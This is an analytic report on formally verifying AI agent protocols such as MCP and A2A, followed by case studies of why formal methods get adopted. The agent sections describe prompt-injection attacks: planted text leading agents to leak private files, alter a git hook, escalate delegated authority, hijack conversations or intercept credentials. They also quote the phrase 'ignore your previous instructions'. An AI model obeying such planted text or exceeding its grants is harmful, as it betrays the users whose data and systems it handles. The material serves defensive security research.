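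The rule that servers must sanitize the text they return is binding, but nobody has stated it precisely enough to prove that a server follows it. Sanitizing text for a database means neutralizing a known set of special characters. A sentence such as "ignore your previous instructions" has no special characters, and it may belong in the text, for example in a news article about prompt injection. A server that fetches web pages can't remove every sentence that might mislead a model and still return the page.

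Zheng and colleagues consider the Agent Client Protocol's file access the most severe of the findings that concern a single protocol. A coding agent can write to files outside its project, and the protocol does not require it to ask the user's permission. Zheng and Zhang give the example of a script that runs automatically whenever a programmer saves a change to the project's history. An attacker could plant text in the project that leads the agent to alter this script, which would then run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer.

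Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 examined SDKs, nine examined combinations of protocols, and seven examined MCP's example servers. Some confirmed that a protection was present, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities. The number of findings that the tests confirmed is uncertain, because the main results list 12, all in MCP, A2A and ACP, while a separate summary of the tests marks eight more as confirmed, in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol.

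### Safe apart, unsafe together

Two programs that each behave correctly can still cause harm together. Zheng and colleagues start from a demonstration by the security company Snyk, in which an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page and another to convert files. The agent follows instructions hidden in the page, reads a private file through the second server, and sends the contents to the attacker through the first. Both servers do what the agent asks, and every message is valid.

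To study such cases formally, the team joined pairs of models with a bridge, which stands for the program that carries information from one protocol to the other. With MCP and A2A, the model checker found this sequence:

1. An MCP tool returns text that contains planted instructions.
2. The bridge passes the text to A2A as part of a task.
3. An agent ends up with more authority than its original grant.
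4. Neither protocol has a complete record of how this happened, because the bridge is outside both.

Across eight such models, the team stated 43 security obligations and found counterexamples to 30. Some failures came from mismatched rules about consent. If one protocol requires the user's approval before an agent deletes a file and another does not, the agent can avoid asking by sending the request through the second. Other failures came from relying on identity. ANP can establish who sent a message, but a verified sender can still send harmful text or pass on too much authority.

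No protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge. MCP's maintainers can say that A2A should limit delegation, A2A's maintainers can say that MCP should deliver safe text, and both can blame the developer who connected the two. Responsibility was similarly unclear in the KelpDAO theft, in which attackers exploited connections between separate systems.

The failure of 30 out of 43 obligations is a poor measure of how dangerous combinations are in practice. Twelve of the 43 are controls, which check that the bridge does nothing improper by itself, such as inventing a login. If all 12 held, 30 of the other 31 failed. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which checks the researchers chose.

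The team also wrote the bridges. A careful developer could build a bridge that treats all tool output as untrusted and never widens a permission, though no specification requires this. The team tested only two of the eight combinations on real software, MCP with MCP and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. It only modeled the other six, including MCP with A2A.

### Small models and old versions

*AgentRFC*, which appeared in March 2026, reports 33 findings from a similar grid of 11 checks and five protocols. These findings are almost certainly not independent support for AgentThread's 35. The papers have the same first two authors, the same labels and the same two-stage method, and *AgentRFC* defers the full evaluation to a "complete version". The similarities suggest that AgentThread is that version.

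| | *AgentRFC*, March 2026 | AgentThread, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in specifications | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on software | 42 | 80 |
| Models of combined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Combined obligations that failed | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The papers differ on one protocol. *AgentRFC* calls ANP the Agent Negotiation Protocol and describes its specification as the least mature of the five. *AgentThread* covers the Agent Network Protocol and credits it with the strongest built-in protections. The later paper may correct a mistake or cover a different protocol. Either way, its results differ from the earlier ones by more than the two added findings.

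The models are small. AgentThread's typically contain three or four agents and allow at most 12 operations. These limits make the ten passes weaker evidence than the 35 failures. The delegation example fails with only three agents, and adding more wouldn't repair it, whereas a pass shows only that no failure exists within the limits.

The researchers chose the checks themselves, which matters more. One check requires every message to leave an audit record. That is sensible for a bank's agents, but TLS would fail it too, because TLS doesn't require either side to keep a log. Designers often leave such matters to the application. The researchers can fairly reply that agent protocols carry authority as well as data, and that application developers often neglect what nobody requires of them. The labels let readers who reject a check set aside the findings that depend on it.

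Some results are also out of date. The team tested version 0.3.25 of A2A's SDK, and version 1.0 of the protocol has since changed its message formats and added signed agent cards. ACP had already merged into A2A. MCP removed protocol sessions in July 2026, so the finding that credentials survive the end of a session no longer applies in that form, although a token can still outlast the job it was issued for. Old versions stay in use for a time, however. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* reports that the new SDKs include a compatibility mode for 0.3, and that the JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 only in July, four months after the specification.

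### What full compliance leaves open

In a newer study, *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined A2A 1.0 itself and found that the delegation problem remains. They assumed that every party obeys each MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, and still found 11 attacks that use only messages the protocol allows.

One weakness in A2A is that it doesn't tie a conversation to the client that started it, as it does with tasks. Suppose Alice's assistant has discussed a contract with a legal agent, and the agent files the discussion under a conversation ID. If Mallory, who has his own account with the same agent, learns the ID, he can start a new task under it, and the agent may answer him using what Alice's assistant told it. Long random IDs would make the attack harder, but systems rarely guard an ID as carefully as a password.

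Another problem involves credentials. Alice's assistant gives a job to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. C needs a password for another service, and its request goes back through B to Alice. She sees only that her own assistant is asking. If she supplies the password, it passes through B, which can keep a copy. A signed agent card wouldn't help, because it proves who published the card, not what the agent will do.

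Engineers have run into a milder form of this problem in ordinary use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant built at Eon, a cloud data company. The assistant's developers found that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person asking. They would still choose the protocol again.

Lotfi and colleagues used language models to extract 929 statements from the A2A specification and turn them into a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions. AgentThread's model of A2A is based on only 17 clauses. The two projects count different things in different versions of the specification, but AgentThread's model is clearly less detailed.

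The researchers report that more than a quarter of the distinct attacks their software accepted were wrong. Five runs produced 17 candidate attacks, and an automated review accepted 16. Three of the researchers checked these by hand. They removed one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack, which left 11.

The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6 percent, which combines the share of reported attacks that are real with the share of real attacks that the method finds. With 11 correct results out of 15, the method could reach that score only if it missed nothing. Nobody knows how many gaps A2A has, so the score can't account for attacks that the software never suggested.

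The researchers used formal tools to check only three of the 11 attacks, including the two above. In each case, a model with A2A's existing protections produced a counterexample, and adding the rule the researchers propose removed it. The evidence for the other eight attacks is the diagram and the researchers' own review.

A complete run cost about $41 in model fees, and each finding required up to 15 minutes of a person's time. Maintainers could easily afford to repeat this for every release. The diagram seems to have been worth building, because when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, all nine it suggested broke some rule of the protocol. Newer models may do better.

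### Proof around a model that can be misled

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026), published in April, starts from the properties a secure MCP system should have. It defines four:

- Tool integrity means that a tool's definition at each call is the one the user approved.
- Data confinement means that restricted data doesn't reach a less trusted server without explicit permission.
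- Privilege boundedness means that an agent never has more power than its grants and its tools allow.
- Context isolation means that what an agent learns from one server doesn't affect its calls to another, unless a policy permits it.

Tool integrity is easy to enforce. The host stores a hash of the definition when the user approves it and compares hashes before every call. This would have caught the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it wouldn't catch a server that changes its code and keeps the same description.

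Context isolation is much harder. If Alice asks her assistant to email Friday's appointments to a colleague, information from the calendar server has to affect the call to the email server. A policy must allow that flow, but then an instruction planted in an appointment can also affect the call. Software can label each piece of text with its origin, but a language model mixes and rewords everything it reads. Acharya and Gupta call detailed tracking through a model intractable.

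The paper proposes a framework but does not implement it. It calculates that the framework would deal with 91 percent of known threats, meaning 21 of the 23 kinds of attack on the paper's own list, and describes this figure as theoretical. It leaves attacks on the model's own reasoning out of scope.

Leaving these out is reasonable, because a proof needs a precise definition of failure. Nobody can list the sentences that will mislead a particular model, or define "misled" for every request a person might make. A proof can instead assume that the model might request any action, and show that the surrounding software allows only certain ones.

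| Question | Can a proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this message come from the agent it names? | Yes, if the keys are secret and the encryption is sound |
| Can a chain of delegation exceed the original grant? | Yes, if something checks every grant |
| Can the assistant use a forbidden tool? | Yes, if every call goes through the checker |
| Will the model obey a planted sentence? | No |
| Is a permitted email the one Alice wanted? | Only if somebody can state exactly which emails she wants |

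In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that the words "also copy Bob" in a document are data being used as authority, and that software outside the model should make this impossible. One of their theorems states that, under its assumptions, data can't expand what an agent is allowed to do. They also show that limiting each agent separately isn't enough, because two agents that are each allowed one purchase can buy the same thing twice.

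They go too far in treating authorization, rather than the model's own behaviour, as the way to control agents. A useful assistant needs broad permissions. An assistant allowed to read all of Alice's mail and reply to her colleagues can do plenty of damage within those permissions, so it still matters how easily the model is fooled. The software that enforces the limits can also fail. Wei and Xiong cite a survey that tested 119 MCP servers with OAuth logins and found an authentication flaw in every one.

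### Cedar rules on tool calls

Amazon already sells a version of this protection in AgentCore, its service for running agents. Developers can write rules in Cedar, the policy language that AWS designed for formal analysis, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against those rules. The gateway blocks forbidden calls regardless of what text led the model to make them.

Rules can be wrong as well, and here formal analysis helps directly. Suppose a company wants to keep its assistant from emailing outsiders, and has two rules:

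1. Allow email to any address at the company.
2. Allow email to anyone in the user's contacts.

Each of the company's rules looks harmless, but a solver checking whether the assistant can email an outsider immediately finds that it can email a contact who works elsewhere. The company then adds a rule that forbids email to any outside address. In the policy language Cedar, rules that forbid an action override rules that permit it, so the solver can now prove that the assistant cannot email any outside address.

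The proof covers every address and every planted instruction, but it doesn't ensure that the emails still allowed are appropriate. An attacker could still trick the assistant into sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague. The guarantee also depends on every call passing through the gateway. If a developer gives the assistant another way to send messages, such as a general tool for running commands, the email rule doesn't apply to messages sent that way.

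Rules that check each call separately also miss some harmful combinations of calls. In Snyk's demonstration, reading a file and contacting a website might each be allowed. To stop the sequence, a policy would have to take into account what the agent had already read. Acharya and Gupta propose rules for pairs of tools, such as refusing any outgoing message after the agent has opened a private file. Such a rule would also block many ordinary tasks, including Alice's request to email her appointments, unless somebody wrote exceptions.

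There don't seem to be published figures on how many AgentCore customers use Cedar rules, or independent tests of how often the rules stop real attacks. AgentCore can also host A2A agents, but the rules would cover only the calls that pass through a customer's gateway. They couldn't control what another company's agent does with the data it receives.

### Replies from maintainers, and what they require

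The clearest response so far came from the A2A project. Lotfi and colleagues reported the conversation and credential attacks to it and proposed fixes, and its Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification. The first fix would require a server to reject a message from anyone who doesn't own the conversation or have permission to join it. The second would require a request for credentials to carry signed evidence of who started the job and which agents had handled it.

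A flaw that arises from combining two protocols is harder to report than a flaw in one because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, there may be no obvious recipient for the report. Since August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both MCP and A2A, so it could assign responsibility for the bridge between them, but hosting both doesn't by itself add a rule to either specification. The foundation also hosts agentgateway, software that applies policies to agents' traffic.

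No organisation that runs an agent protocol appears to require formal analysis yet. MCP's test suite and A2A's testing kit only check software against the specification, so a product with all 11 gaps in A2A would still pass. Even the IETF's panel for TLS can only recommend formal analysis, and neither MCP nor A2A seems to have a similar panel.

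## Drivers and barriers across the cases

The table below compares the eight cases. "Trigger" means the event or problem usually named as the cause, whether or not it was the real cause.

| Case | Launch | Trigger | Years from trigger to adoption | Stage reached | Who bore the loss | Who could enforce | Proved or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors | 1993 (Pentium) | Division bug, 1994 | 5, to production use | Default in-house, for arithmetic | Intel | Intel's managers | Arithmetic matches its standard |
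| TLS 1.3 | 1995 (as SSL) | Attacks, 2009 to 2014 | 2 to 7, to the 2016 analyses | Done for 1.3, optional for extensions | Users and websites | IETF working group | Keys stay secret and both sides agree on them |
| HTTPS | Mid-1990s | Firesheep, 2010; Snowden, 2013 | 4 to 6, to half of page loads | Default on the public web, partly enforced | Visitors | Browser makers | Encryption and a valid certificate |
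| Smart contracts | 2015 | DAO theft, 2016 | 1.5, to the first verified contracts | Used by some projects | Depositors | Nobody | Chosen properties of single contracts |
| Connected devices | No single date | Mirai, 2016 | 3 to 11, depending on the law | Legally binding in Britain | Attack targets such as Dyn | Governments and retailers | Unique passwords, a contact, a stated update period |
| AWS | 2006 | Recurring bugs, 2011 | Up to 4, to use by seven teams | Used on chosen systems | Customers and AWS | AWS's managers | Designs survive modelled failures |
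| seL4 | 2009 | None | Not applicable | Used by specialists | Makers and users of the final product | Certification bodies | C code matches its specification |
| Agent protocols (MCP) | 2024 | No single incident | Not applicable; first rules 4 months after launch | Implemented, optional | Users and server owners | Hosts and gateways | Token checks on servers that opt in |

An average of the waiting times would be meaningless because they end at different milestones, such as production use of a proof, a new law, or half of all page loads.

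### Do incidents cause adoption?

Intel set up its verification group within months of the recall. Ethereum's developers were discussing proof at their conference three months after the DAO theft. But adoption came later in both cases, if at all. Intel didn't use proof in production until 1999, and most smart contract projects still rely on audits ten years after the theft.

Other incidents changed little for a long time. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on TLS led to a narrow patch, and researchers were still reviving the attack 18 years later.

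Mirai is a better test because many organisations and governments faced the same botnet, so the incident itself can't explain why their responses differed. Deutsche Telekom, whose own customers lost service, acted quickly, while most camera makers did not. Governments differed just as much. Binding rules came three to eleven years later where they were adopted, and the US federal government introduced only a voluntary label.

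Adoption also happened without a public disaster. AWS engineers adopted TLA+ because they themselves kept finding bugs. MCP's maintainers added login rules within four months and cited no particular incident. IBM expanded its formal verification work without having to pay for a recall.

A reform's coming soon after a failure is weak evidence that the failure caused it, because failures are so common that one will precede almost any reform. Suppose a platform has a serious failure every two years. A reform adopted on a random date will follow the latest failure by one year on average, even if nobody who worked on the reform had heard of the failure. For cryptocurrency, which had 11 wallet breaches in November 2026 alone, the average gap would be a day or two.

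The case that an incident drove adoption is stronger when there is evidence of what people did differently because of it. Harrison's account of investment at Intel provides some of this evidence, but the AWS engineers' accounts don't link the use of TLA+ to the 2011 outage. Incidents seem able to free up money and lead to earlier decisions, but only where somebody already has a reason to act and a way to do it.

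### Five conditions, and the case that fits each one worst

Five conditions might explain why some cases went further than others. The grades below are judgements made with the results already known, so they probably overstate how much the conditions explain.

| Case | Widely adopted in its setting? | Fixer bears the loss | Tools ready | Small, stable specification | Hard to repair | Enforcement point |
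|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTTPS | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| AWS | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Connected devices | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Smart contracts | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| seL4 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
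| Agent protocols (MCP) | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |

**The party able to fix the problem bears the loss.** This explains the Intel case very well but the HTTPS case very badly. Visitors bore the risk of unencrypted pages and only site owners could encrypt them, yet nearly all public page loads in Chrome now use HTTPS. Browser makers achieved this by labelling unencrypted sites "Not secure", which shifted some of the loss to their owners. Britain's fines shift loss to device makers in much the same way. The loss can therefore start with a party unable to fix the problem, provided that somebody has the power to shift it.

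**Tools were ready beforehand.** Tools were at least partly ready in every case in the table, including those where little adoption followed, so we can't tell from the table how much readiness matters. Connected devices are the weakest evidence that it does. Giving each camera its own password requires no new technology, but Britain didn't ban shared default passwords until more than seven years after the Mirai botnet. seL4 is nearly as weak an example, since its proof has been freely available since 2014. TLS 1.2 better illustrates the effect of lacking tools, because researchers had to invent a new definition of security before they could prove parts of its handshake secure.

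**The specification is small and stable.** AWS is the exception, since its services are enormous and keep changing. But its engineers picked out the dangerous parts and described each in under 1,000 lines, so a specification's size is partly a choice. Stability matters more for the specification than for the product, since Intel's designs kept changing while the standard for arithmetic stayed the same.

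**Faults are hard to repair after release.** This alone has not made smart contracts the most thoroughly verified software. AWS took up formal methods even though it can replace its own code at any time. Difficult repairs make prevention more valuable, but mainly to whoever bears the loss from a failure. Intel bore that loss and also decided whether to verify. With smart contracts, the loss falls mostly on depositors, who don't make that decision.

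**An enforcement point exists.** AWS also fits this driver badly, because formal methods spread there from engineer to engineer before managers set aside time for them. Some potential enforcers don't use their power. The companies behind AI assistants could refuse MCP servers that expose private data without a login, but the protocol doesn't require them to. Zheng and colleagues found that only one of the five agent protocols they studied enforces a security-relevant control in practice.

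Even so, enforcement matches the results best. Adoption succeeded in every case with a clear enforcement point and in no others. This reasoning could be circular, because an enforcer is easy to spot after it has enforced something, so the test is whether it had the power beforehand. Google did in the case of HTTPS. An article from the company TinyFish puts Chrome's share of the browser market at roughly 54 percent while Google was pressing sites to switch. The article contrasts this with internet routing, where thousands of independent networks would have to act.

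### What practitioners say

Formal methods specialists describe the barriers differently. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 of them and received 130 responses. Asked what limits wider use in industry, 71.5 percent chose engineers' lack of training. Poorly maintained academic tools and poor integration with the design process each got 66.9 percent. Only 26.9 percent chose high cost with no immediate benefit.

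Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) collected 216 survey responses for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, mainly through professional groups and mailing lists. Half the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. They rated scaling up to large systems as the toughest challenge, followed by skills and education. Private interest was their strongest reason for using formal methods, and regulators were a minor one.

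For *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, Davis (2013) surveyed 31 people in US aerospace, 11 of them at her own employer, Rockwell Collins. Of their 120 comments about barriers, 27 concerned education. Some respondents complained that certifying authorities gave no credit for formal methods. Davis concludes that a top-level decision to use formal methods could overcome most of the barriers involving cost, certification and the way companies run projects.

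The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025). They interviewed 30 people who prove that code meets its specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. The main test of whether proof is worthwhile was how critical the software is, which 22 of the 29 cited. Nineteen said the expertise required holds back adoption, and 12 said it is difficult to keep proofs up to date.

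#### Training and cost

The cases suggest that lack of training is easier to overcome than the surveys imply. AWS engineers got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks, and Intel's graphics group trained about 85 people in two weeks. But these were motivated people using fairly automatic tools, and a proof like seL4's needs much deeper expertise. Low demand may also explain part of the skills shortage, since an engineer has little reason to learn a method that no employer asks for.

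Cost looks less important in the 2020 survey than in the cases, probably because the survey asked about the cost of the methods, whereas adoption in the cases depended more on who pays when a product fails. The survey option closest to that issue was that many companies give too little attention to quality and security, which 56.2 percent of respondents chose. One expert complained that "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development". Ten of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed mentioned costs and benefits when discussing barriers, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

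#### Who should lead

Garavel and colleagues also asked experts who could best drive wider use. Universities and research institutes were each chosen by 63.8 percent, and large industrial companies by 50 percent. Governments weren't among the listed options, though some experts wrote them in.

In the cases, universities supplied many of the methods, but decisions by Intel, browser makers and lawmakers got people to adopt them. Regulators were rated low in the other survey because, according to Gleirscher and Marmsoler, safety standards did not require formal methods even at their highest levels, so regulators had given engineers little reason to use them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler think a firm requirement could change this quickly.

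#### Maintenance and scale

The surveys differ on maintenance. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated it the least difficult of the challenges listed, while Brugger and colleagues call it a major barrier. This is probably because the first survey included model checking and other fairly automatic methods. Respondents who used theorem proving were among the most likely to find maintenance difficult. The seL4 team also found it difficult, because a small change to the code could require a great deal of proof repair.

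Scale may be less of an obstacle for people who have learned to divide up a problem. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven industrial users of Dezyne, a tool that checks models of embedded software and generates code from them. These users could handle large systems by splitting them into components, much as AWS did. But one author works for Dezyne's maker, and the study didn't include companies that had tried the tool and given up.

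That weakness affects all of these surveys to some degree. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 develop tools they use themselves. These people know what makes proof difficult, but they may know less about why a manager who has never considered proof chooses something else. Davis included nine novices, who worried less about tools and more about misconceptions.

Most of this evidence also predates AI agents that can write long proofs. A newer survey, *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), covers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Practitioners in the survey named integration costs, limited support for programming languages and the effort of writing specifications as their main barriers. According to the paper, AI makes formal proofs easier to produce but doesn't ensure that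 the specification is right.

### One adopter or many

A company can decide whether to pay for a proof without waiting for others, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many other companies use proofs. A proof is worth buying when p × L is greater than C, where p is how much the proof reduces the chance of a failure, L is the cost of that failure, and C is the cost of the proof. If the proof cost $6 million, as seL4's did, and the failure would cost $475 million, as Intel's did, the proof would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of failure by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

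The number of existing adopters can determine whether a security standard becomes widely adopted. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem, because the first to adopt are left worse off.

Three email standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, help receiving servers detect messages with a forged sender, but they depend on many domain owners publishing the necessary records. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reports that DMARC reached only 4.6 percent adoption in two years, even though it was designed for gradual deployment.

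Internet routing has the same problem. RPKI lets a network check whether another network is entitled to announce a block of addresses and reject the announcement if it isn't. *SoK: An Introspective Analysis of RPKI Security* (2024) calls the deployment problem circular, because operators put off adopting a system that few others use. One proposal is for networks that check announcements to warn their neighbours about hijacked addresses. Operators that haven't adopted RPKI would then get some of the benefit and might see the value of adopting it.

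Proofs and standards therefore tend to spread differently. A company can use proofs successfully without the practice spreading to others, and Intel's proofs don't benefit people who buy a competitor's chip. A standard can remain a minority choice for years and then spread rapidly, as HTTPS did after 2015.

A proof about a shared standard can be hard to fund because it benefits everyone who uses the standard. No single browser maker or website had much reason to pay for all of the analysis of TLS 1.3's design, and public money paid for part of it. Verified code can avoid this difficulty if it goes into a component that many people already use, like the verified cryptography in Firefox.

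### Eight cases are not many

These cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. Suppose 100 platforms suffer a bad failure and ten of them then adopt stronger methods. If writers cover all ten but only five of the other 90, a reader will find 15 cases and conclude that two-thirds of platforms reform after a failure, when only 10 percent do.

Platforms that never adopt formal verification or security standards often leave little to study. Some early online games died after failing to keep out cheats, and nobody had much reason to record which protections their developers had considered. Non-adoption is easier to study for DNSSEC and RPKI because people kept trying to deploy them.

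Some successes are also missing from the record. Experts in the 2020 survey said that some companies keep their use of formal methods secret and that successful tools often stop being called "formal methods". The record may therefore understate how much verification companies do, even though it overstates how often failures lead to reform.

With so few cases, some condition is likely to look convincing by chance. A condition unrelated to adoption, with a 50 percent chance of matching each outcome, would have about a 14 percent chance of matching at least six of the eight. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one does so is about 54 percent. The enforcement condition clearly matches four cases, but the other four are graded "partly", and a different reader could reasonably count those for or against it.

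The eight cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. The same browser makers shaped both TLS 1.3 and the spread of HTTPS, and IBM's engineers had seen what Intel's bug cost the company.

A fairer study would list every computing platform launched in a given year, before anyone knew which would become secure, and follow them all. It would take decades, and many of the platforms would disappear before they had enough users to be worth attacking.
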